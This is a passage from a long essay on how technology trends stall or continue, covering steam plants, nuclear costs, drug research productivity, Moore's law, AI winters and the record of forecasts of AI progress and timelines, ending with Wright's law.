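But American plants stopped well short of even that. Hotter steam would have raised their efficiency, but above about 600°C ordinary boiler steels slowly stretch and corrode. The Eddystone station near Philadelphia opened around 1960 with steam at 649°C, and its operators lowered the temperature after repeated trouble. Fuel was cheap, so other American utilities went back to cooler steam and simpler plants. Engineers elsewhere kept improving efficiency, reaching 47% in Denmark in 1998 and about 49% in China more recently, though both countries count fuel energy in a way that adds a percentage point or two.

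An observer in 1960 could have quickly calculated the theoretical limit on power plant efficiency, but that limit would have been a poor guide to where the American average would stop rising. Operators were running the newest plant below its design temperature, which was a better clue.

The plateau also applies only to plants that run on steam alone. In a combined-cycle plant, gas burns in a turbine at around 1,600°C, and the hot exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. The best of these plants are more than 60% efficient. A 1960 forecast that efficiency wouldn't get much above 50% would have been right about steam plants but wrong about power stations in general.

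### The cost of American nuclear power

US nuclear plants became much more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. According to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

Planners had expected nuclear plants to get cheaper, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a thing as they make more of it. Analysts express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time total output doubles. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% for 107 American plants, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Changes in reactor design don't explain the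 increase. The industry built four standard designs in large numbers, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Montgomery and Quirk documented the rising cost of nuclear power in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), more than a year before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident, which people often blame for the rise, made it worse. Montgomery and Quirk trace the increases before 1970 mainly to bottlenecks, as orders jumped from 7 reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967 and neither the suppliers nor the licensing staff could keep up. After 1970, they argue, new safety and environmental requirements were the main cause.

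How regulators introduced the rules may have mattered as much as the rules themselves. They often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. IFP cites a 1980 study that found construction workers on nuclear sites lost or wasted nearly 75% of their working hours. This fits with Eash-Gates and colleagues' finding that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72% of the cost increase for one standard plant from 1976 to 1987.

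Signs of trouble with nuclear costs appeared very early. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, cheap enough to compete with coal. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost around $1 billion on such fixed-price contracts, but buyers kept using the prices to estimate what later plants would cost. A government report of March 1968, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, found that costs had risen by 15–20% in a year.

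The best evidence available at the time was how utilities revised their own estimates. For plants ordered in 1966 without a fixed price, the average estimate was $122 per kilowatt in January 1967 and $429 by April 1976. Montgomery and Quirk list eight revisions in between, all upward. If estimates are unbiased, each revision is about as likely to be down as up, so the chance of eight rises in a row is about 1 in 256. General inflation accounts for some of the increase, since prices rose 67% between 1968 and 1976, but a good estimate would have allowed for at least part of that. Executives kept calling the problem temporary. In 1970 the president of Westinghouse's power business blamed much of the delay on the rush of orders and said plants would take a steady five years to build once the rush had passed.

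Nuclear power does not seem bound to get more expensive. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. It attributes this mostly to domestic suppliers and stable rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and describes a continuous decline in construction costs in South Korea.

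Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that those figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and accused the researchers of cherry-picking data. They have a point about interest, because it adds far more to the cost of slow projects. IFP estimated that financing would nearly double the cost of two recent reactors in Georgia. Cost figures from China and South Korea also get little independent checking. But none of these problems is large enough to turn a fall by half into a rise like America's.

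Samadi's 2018 review, *The experience curve theory and its application*, found that experience predicts the cost of generating electricity well for small units that factories make in bulk, such as solar panels, and badly for large, complex plants. A forecaster who applied a learning rate from mass-produced goods to nuclear plants would have predicted falling construction costs, but those costs rose. Operators did learn to get more from American reactors, which produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s.

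### New drugs per research dollar

In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell counts the new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

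Over the same decades, the tools of drug research improved greatly. The cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of computing, and laboratories learned to screen huge numbers of chemicals. Scannell offers two main explanations for why this didn't help. One is that new drugs have to beat old ones, which still work and become much cheaper. When a patent expires, competitors sell the same medicine at around a tenth of the price. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore moved on to diseases that nobody could treat well, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

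The other explanation is that the laboratory models of those diseases are poor. Tests in infected animals predict well whether an antibiotic will work in people, but no animal test works nearly as well for Alzheimer's drugs, so a company can screen a million compounds and still pick the wrong one. Scannell therefore expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, since it helped most with chemistry, which wasn't what held drug development back.

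Researchers could already see the decline by 1980, when *Nature* published an article on what was slowing drug innovation. But people can see a decline and still misjudge how long it will last. In 1997 some observers took the rapid progress against AIDS for a new golden age, but the measure kept falling for another 13 years.

Then, around 2010, it began to rise slightly. Regulators had approved 20 to 30 drugs a year for decades, and that number has since roughly doubled, partly because genetics helped companies find drugs for rare diseases. Each new drug suits fewer patients, though, so the count exaggerates the gain. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) estimates that a new drug costs over $3.5 billion and concludes that the industry's difficulties continue despite the recent stabilisation.

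Even at the worst of the decline, the number of drugs approved each year held steady. Drugs per dollar fell because companies spent more each year. Patients also kept all the earlier medicines, at falling prices. In 2005 it was therefore defensible to say either that drug discovery was collapsing or that medicine kept improving.

### When a steady trend needs more and more research

Moore's law seems to be the opposite of Eroom's law, but the two have something in common. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

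growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If each researcher's productivity stays the same, a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues tested this on chips. They took growth in chip density as a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold. Since growth didn't speed up, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18.

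Every version shows a large decline, but its size depends on whose spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide version gives an 8-fold fall, while counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

Other fields look similar. American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research on improving corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. For new drugs, research productivity fell 11-fold from 1970 to 2007, a smaller fall than Scannell's hundredfold mainly because the count starts 20 years later. Research productivity did rise for cotton, if research on pests and weeds is counted too. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so progress can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

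Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to expect each doubling of chip density to take the same amount of work. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, and going from 32 million to 64 million is a much larger step than going from one to two. The choice of scale matters here too, because research looks ever less productive when progress is measured in percentages and ever more productive when it is measured in transistors. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It found that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research, but that their growth has weakened once patents are taken into account. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, so this doesn't settle what has become scarce.

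The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems, because on either account a straight line on a logarithmic graph can depend on an input that keeps growing. In the chip figures, an 18-fold rise in research over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would instead take about 14% longer than the last, and the doubling time would stretch from two years to four in roughly 15 years. The slowdown would be gradual and hard to notice in the first few years.

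### What stopped in the AI winters

The "AI winters" were mainly collapses in funding and confidence, though sceptics often cite them as proof that AI progress stalls. Historians usually date them to about 1974–80 and from 1987 well into the 1990s.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI for Britain's research council, and British funding shrank. The American military's research agency cut its AI funding too soon afterwards. The next collapse began in 1987, when companies stopped buying the expensive specialised computers that ran AI programs. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, prominent AI researchers, had warned at a conference in 1984 that business enthusiasm had got out of hand and that a "winter" would follow.

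Chess ratings provide a way to measure the progress of chess programs. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against that opponent. In 1967, Mac Hack played at about 1,500, a decent club level. The best program was at about 2,000 in 1978, in the middle of the first winter, and Belle reached master level in 1983 with about 2,250. Deep Thought was at about 2,550 in 1988, just after the second winter began, and in 1997 its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated around 2,800. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year up to 1988 and by perhaps 30 a year after that, if we credit Deep Blue with Kasparov's rating. The winters cannot be identified from these ratings alone.

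Chess is a favourable example. Much of the gain came from faster computers, which kept arriving whatever anyone thought of AI. Investors had paid for other things, such as programs that would replace human experts. Nobody kept a comparable score for those, and progress on them may well have stalled.

Chess programs also cost little to develop, and IBM paid for Deep Blue. Today's leading AI models require enormous spending on chips and electricity, so a loss of confidence among investors could slow measured progress much more than it did in 1974 or 1987. Performance kept rising when funding collapsed in those winters, but it might not in another one.

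### Causes and early signs

These cases are a biased sample, because most of them are famous for having stopped improving. Few people write histories of the technologies that improved on schedule, or of the thousands that failed before anyone charted their progress. Solar power, which forecasters wrongly expected to level off, would belong on a very different list. Nobody can calculate how often trends stop from examples like these. That calculation requires a sample chosen without regard to whether progress continued, such as the large collections of cost records that statisticians use to put error bars on trends.

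The cases are more useful for showing where to look for early signs of a slowdown. These signs tended to appear in a related quantity, such as heat, orders or spending, while the best-known measure still seemed to be improving.

| What stalled | Main cause | Early sign | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | Heat, and too little military use for more speed | The US cut back its Mach 3 bomber in 1961 | Fuel efficiency of airliners |
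| Supersonic passenger flight | Fuel costs, noise and a legal ban | Airlines dropped their options in 1973 | Fuel efficiency of airliners |
| Processor clock speed | Overheating once voltages stopped falling | Heat per square millimetre was climbing by 2001 | Transistors per chip |
| Efficiency of US steam plants | Costly steels and cheap fuel | Operators ran a new plant below its design temperature | Combined gas and steam plants |
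| Cost of US nuclear plants (it rose) | Bottlenecks, then changing rules and rework | Utilities revised their estimates only upward | Output of existing reactors |
| New drugs per research dollar | Cheap older drugs and poor models of the remaining diseases | Spending rose while approvals stayed flat | The stock of cheap, effective drugs |
| Chip density (no stall by 2014) | Each doubling needed more research | Research effort grew much faster than results | Density itself, at rising cost |
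| AI funding, from 1974 and 1987 | Results fell short of promises | Leading researchers warned of inflated hopes in 1984 | Chess ratings |

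## How forecasts of limits and of progress have fared

Solar power is the usual example of a technology that forecasters kept expecting to level off. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that capacity would reach 244 gigawatts by 2030, an average of 10 or 11 new gigawatts a year. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010, passed the 2030 figure in 2016, and added nearly 350 gigawatts in 2023 alone.

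The IEA made the same bad projection for years. Astral Codex Ten discusses a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the *Outlook*. Edition after edition started from the latest, higher figure for annual additions and projected that they would stay roughly flat, but actual additions kept rising.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced. That is a fair reply for any one year. But governments kept adding policies and factories kept cutting costs, so a projection that left out further changes was bound to be too low. Even enthusiasts such as Greenpeace were too cautious, with a 2009 scenario that projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, when the world had about 1,400 by the end of 2023.

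According to Astral Codex Ten, the United Nations has also repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon flatten. The essay's main example is a paper from early 2026 that fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons just before a new model scored far above it. These forecasters were right that the trends must end. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling, and in late 2025 BloombergNEF analysts expected solar additions to dip slightly in 2026. The mistake was to keep forecasting an immediate end without treating the earlier misses as evidence.

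### The many ends of Moore's law

Peter Lee of Microsoft joked that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Around 1980, many engineers thought that light could not print chip features much smaller than one micrometre. The economist Rebecca Henderson later traced how that limit kept moving. Engineers had calculated it from the lenses and chemicals of the day and mistook it for a law of optics. Chipmakers still print with light, but at a much shorter wavelength, and the features are now less than a twentieth of a micrometre.

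In 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, warned in *Science* that several problems just ahead had no known solutions. One was that the insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it. Packan was right about the problem, and nobody had a proven fix at the time, but Intel switched to a different insulating material in 2007. That year Gordon Moore predicted that the trend would continue for another 10 to 15 years.

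Parts of these warnings came true. Clock speeds stalled. In 2015 Intel's chief executive admitted that the company's two-year cycle had lengthened to about two and a half years. Memory cells, which fill much of a modern chip, barely shrank between the leading manufacturing processes of 2020 and 2023. Moore's law has weakened one part at a time, so a forecaster who had predicted a specific slowdown would have a much better record than one who announced that the whole trend was over.

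### Has AI hit a wall?

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the method behind nearly all current AI. Marcus has since said that the essay was about the limits of "pure scaling", or improving a model only by making it bigger and giving it more data and computing power. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored roughly twice as high as GPT-3 on MMLU. Scaling could still produce at least one more large improvement, and anyone who took the title to mean that AI would soon stop improving was misled.

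Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools built around the model, such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, and counts this as a vindication. It is only a partial one, because the essay called for combining neural networks with older rule-based methods, but its title gave no hint that the combination would arrive so soon or work so well. Its complaint about reliability has held up best. Marcus's newer prediction, that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, is easier to check. The index measures the share of online jobs an AI can complete.

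In November 2024, insiders reported another apparent limit. News reports described disappointment at OpenAI with its next large model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results had plateaued from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Within weeks OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, rose from 2% to 24%.

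Sutskever's claim was much narrower than the headlines suggested, and it held up for a while. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged that pretraining was giving weaker returns than it used to, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. By the following spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt expected companies to scale up pretraining substantially during 2026 and to get large returns from it. The slowdown may therefore have been temporary.

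The release of GPT-5 brought another round of doubt. In August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Wiblin (2026) recalls that expected dates for transformative AI moved earlier after the first reasoning models, then in the second half of 2025 moved later than they had been before those models. Yet within six months of GPT-5's release, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had grown about fivefold, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

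Each of these claims was about one source of gains, and AI then improved mostly through another. A related error is to assume that future AI will be good at the same things as current AI. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects examples. In an influential 2013 study of automation, Frey and Osborne held that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. A few years later, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, just before it began producing text and images. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, doesn't mention programming or mathematics.

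Erdil proposes estimating how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to do it, at least for tasks that AI can't yet do. He concedes that extending the trend often works better for tasks AI can already do a little. The brain-based method is also imprecise. His own estimate of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 comes from a range of possible computing requirements that spans at least 15 powers of ten.

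### Promises that came late

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised high volumes of cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* says that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk promised full autonomy within about a year.

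Brin's forecast came closest. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years late and only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without selling such a car. Tesla's drive from Los Angeles to New York didn't happen on time. The company began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and an employee in each.

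By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, which shows that the technology can work. Its service is still tiny next to Uber's, whose drivers make more than 35 million trips a day. Sceptics who said in 2019 that driverless taxis would never come were wrong, but a city that planned its roads around Musk's dates would have made a much bigger mistake.

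Predictions of human-level AI go back decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had already predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Some early forecasts look more reasonable today. Erdil notes that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and arrived at 2029, which is close to the middle of the dates now being debated.

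Long-range forecasts can also set dates that are too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and how soon anyone could afford it, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds most of her assumptions right and her date about twenty years too late. Because human-level AI doesn't exist yet, the essay can only judge her date against newer forecasts.

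The effects of AI on jobs have mostly arrived later than predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would do better. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that his remark was too broad and that he meant reading images. Software did get good at that, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals had other reasons to keep employing them.

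Sometimes a predicted advance arrives months late and has a smaller effect than the forecast suggested. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt judged that this had not come true. AI probably did write most of the code that Anthropic kept, but staff reported working only 20–40% faster, so the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much useful work gets done.

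In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company announced on schedule that it had met the goal. OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast judged by an outsider. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

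### Tournaments and surveys

A writer can easily pick anecdotes like these to suit an argument. Tournaments are better evidence because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score all the answers.

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of how well AI models would score on two tests a year later. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland, an experienced forecaster, admitted that he and the crowd had badly underestimated both, and moved his median date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050.

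In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on questions of all kinds, and 80 experts in the subjects being forecast. When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached on the MATH benchmark and 7.2% to its score on MMLU, while experts had given 21.4% and 25%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by then and experts 8.6%.

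This wasn't a general gloom about technology. The same people were too optimistic about how cheap clean hydrogen would become.

In a study the institute published in 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. Separate testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, so those experts had underestimated what AI could already do.

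Late in 2025 the institute also released forecasts from a standing panel of over 300 experts, who gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI had a part in solving two within about a year. The panel clearly thought this unlikely by 2026, since it spread its 60% over 15 years, but the early solutions don't prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

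People who follow AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 forecasters that the website AI Digest ran around the start of that year. The starting scores below include o3 where it had a result. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so anything above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

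| Test | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

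Some forecasters argued that Cybench was a hard test but did not extend its past trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, which might suggest that their models could help attackers. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters had good reason to expect scores to keep climbing, since companies were training hard for that test and scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually rise until the test saturates. Their forecasts were still too high. Epoch AI can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%, since it estimates that only 5–10% of the questions are faulty.

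The 421 forecasters were not a representative sample. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner forecast higher scores but were no more accurate overall.

The same forecasters missed by far more on AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk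 from medium to high, which it did.

Surveys of AI researchers cover much longer periods, and the answers depend on the wording. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when every *occupation* could be fully automated, they gave 2116. Rephrasing the question moved the answer by 69 years, so the group doesn't really have a date in mind. The medians in a survey one year earlier were also far apart, at 2060 and 2164.

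Even a good record may not last. Cotra came third of the 421 in 2025. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By early March she thought that forecast was too low, and METR's November figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra is near the top of her range. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten of her other forecasts for the year. She had thought AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Over the summer she decided that this forecast had failed too, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

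### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

Few forecasters have publicly revised their forecasts as often as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and Lifland have published their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the dates by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

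| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January 2026 dates as a retreat from 2027. AI Futures Project replied that they had compared medians with what had been the single most likely year. A median falls later than the most likely year when there is a fair chance of a long delay, and both medians were already after 2027 when the scenario came out. The correction is right, but a scenario with a year in its title was bound to sound like a prediction of that year, and the dates had moved back by three or four years.

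Lifland openly attributes part of his mid-2024 revision to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. The two men's medians were 21 years apart in 2022 and three in 2025. Some of that agreement therefore came from social influence, so their forecasts shouldn't count as two independent judgments.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. The main reasons included faster growth in METR's time horizons and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. In August, the group estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% at the start of the year. The scenario's worst miss was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI. China also hadn't merged its AI companies into a national project, as the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

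The August update also expressed somewhat more confidence, because three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date. Each method extended a recent trend, in METR's time horizons, the speed-up reported by programmers, or AI companies' revenue, so all three were likely to be wrong together if the trends changed. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up and attributed most of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

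The forecasters now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They also changed the question in August, and now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, which makes the dates earlier without any new evidence.

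Whether they have overcorrected depends on METR's estimate. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, much of the surprise disappears. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but a co-founder's agreement is hardly an outside check. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 below half, though not far below, and warns that some people are overreacting.

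### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's forecasts are useful because he gives numbers and admits his mistakes. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 he cut this to 15%. In spring 2026, just over a year after the first forecast, he raised it back to about 26%, or 30% on a slightly easier definition.

The cut in August 2025 was based on METR's trend. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate gives 15 to 16 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is about two and a half times as long.

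Another inaccurate forecast concerned software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but found it was closer to 20 times as long. He plausibly attributes this to AI's ability to write its own tests, run them and keep fixing what fails, so that a mistake along the way rarely ruins the project. Companies can also easily train AI on such tasks, which adds to the advantage. AI's judgment in less clear-cut cases was improving much more slowly.

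He again underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development, expecting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi notes.

Greenblatt's forecast may have been slightly too high, though, for ordinary work inside AI companies. In late 2025 he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks close to a day long. In October, OpenAI reported a success rate of only 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt measured a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project. Overall, his forecasts were too low for tasks a computer can check and roughly right, or a little high, for messier ones.

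Greenblatt also gave only a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel laureates in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. To allow an earlier test, he sketched what the prediction would require by September 2026, which was AI that could usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. OpenAI's figures are far below that level, although Anthropic's deadline is still some months away.

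### Which way the errors lean

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI's test scores than overestimated them. The general forecasters of 2021 and 2022 were far too low, while AI Digest's respondents were close. Across the respondents' five forecasts, the ratio of actual gain to forecast gain ran from 0.6 to 1.7, with a median of 1.1. A forecaster with that record has little reason to shift the central estimate but good reason to widen the range around it, leaving more room above than below. Forecasts can also be too high. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred.

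These misses aren't independent. Nearly all come from 2021 to 2026, when AI companies were increasing their spending very quickly, so the tournaments cover much of the same period of rapid growth. If spending stopped growing, forecasters' tendency to err in one direction could reverse.

Forecasts of effects have been further off, in both directions. By the same calculation, the revenue of the three AI companies grew 2.3 times as much as forecasters expected, while public concern rose only about an eighth as much as they expected. The early promises were mostly that AI would take over a whole job, such as driving or radiology, where the hardest tenth of the work or a regulator's approval can delay the rest. Revenue can grow as soon as a product comes out, because customers only have to find it useful as it is.

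A forecast of jobs based on a forecast of test scores has to add time for everything the test leaves out, including the messiness that Naam stresses. For driverless cars, the work the tests left out took longer than most of the original promises had allowed for the whole project.

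## Extending a trend with error bars

The record of AI forecasts is a reason to use wide ranges, but it isn't enough to determine how wide they should be. Statisticians have worked out how wide to make the ranges for the costs of technologies such as solar panels and memory chips, by making thousands of forecasts from past dates and measuring how far each one missed. The same method gives a much wider range for AI's time horizons than most charts suggest.

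### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally about transistors on a chip, but forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, the cost instead falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published the idea in 1936, after plotting the labour cost of a plane against the number built, according to Phenomenal World's *Learning Curves* (2023).

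If *p* is the cost, *t* the time in years and *Z* cumulative production, the two rules are

Moore: *p* = *a* e^(μ*t*)

Wright: *p* = *b* *Z*^ω

where *a* and *b* are constants, and μ and ω are negative when the technology is getting cheaper. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω at −0.38. Each doubling of production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23%.

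The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate. It usually does, even when yearly output jumps around. According to an approximation that Lafond and colleagues derived, when output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth rate of output. Their two estimates of how fast solar panels get cheaper, one from each law, agree to within half a percent.

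In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so knowing how erratic a technology is helps more than picking the right law.

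The choice matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise something. If Wright's law describes a cause, extra production brings costs down sooner. But cheap products also sell more, so lower costs could be causing the extra production. Our World in Data cites a study of American weapons in the Second World War, when the war rather than low prices set the demand. Prices fell quickly as production grew, and more slowly after the war. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites contrary evidence from fields that kept improving exponentially although the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, did not grow exponentially.

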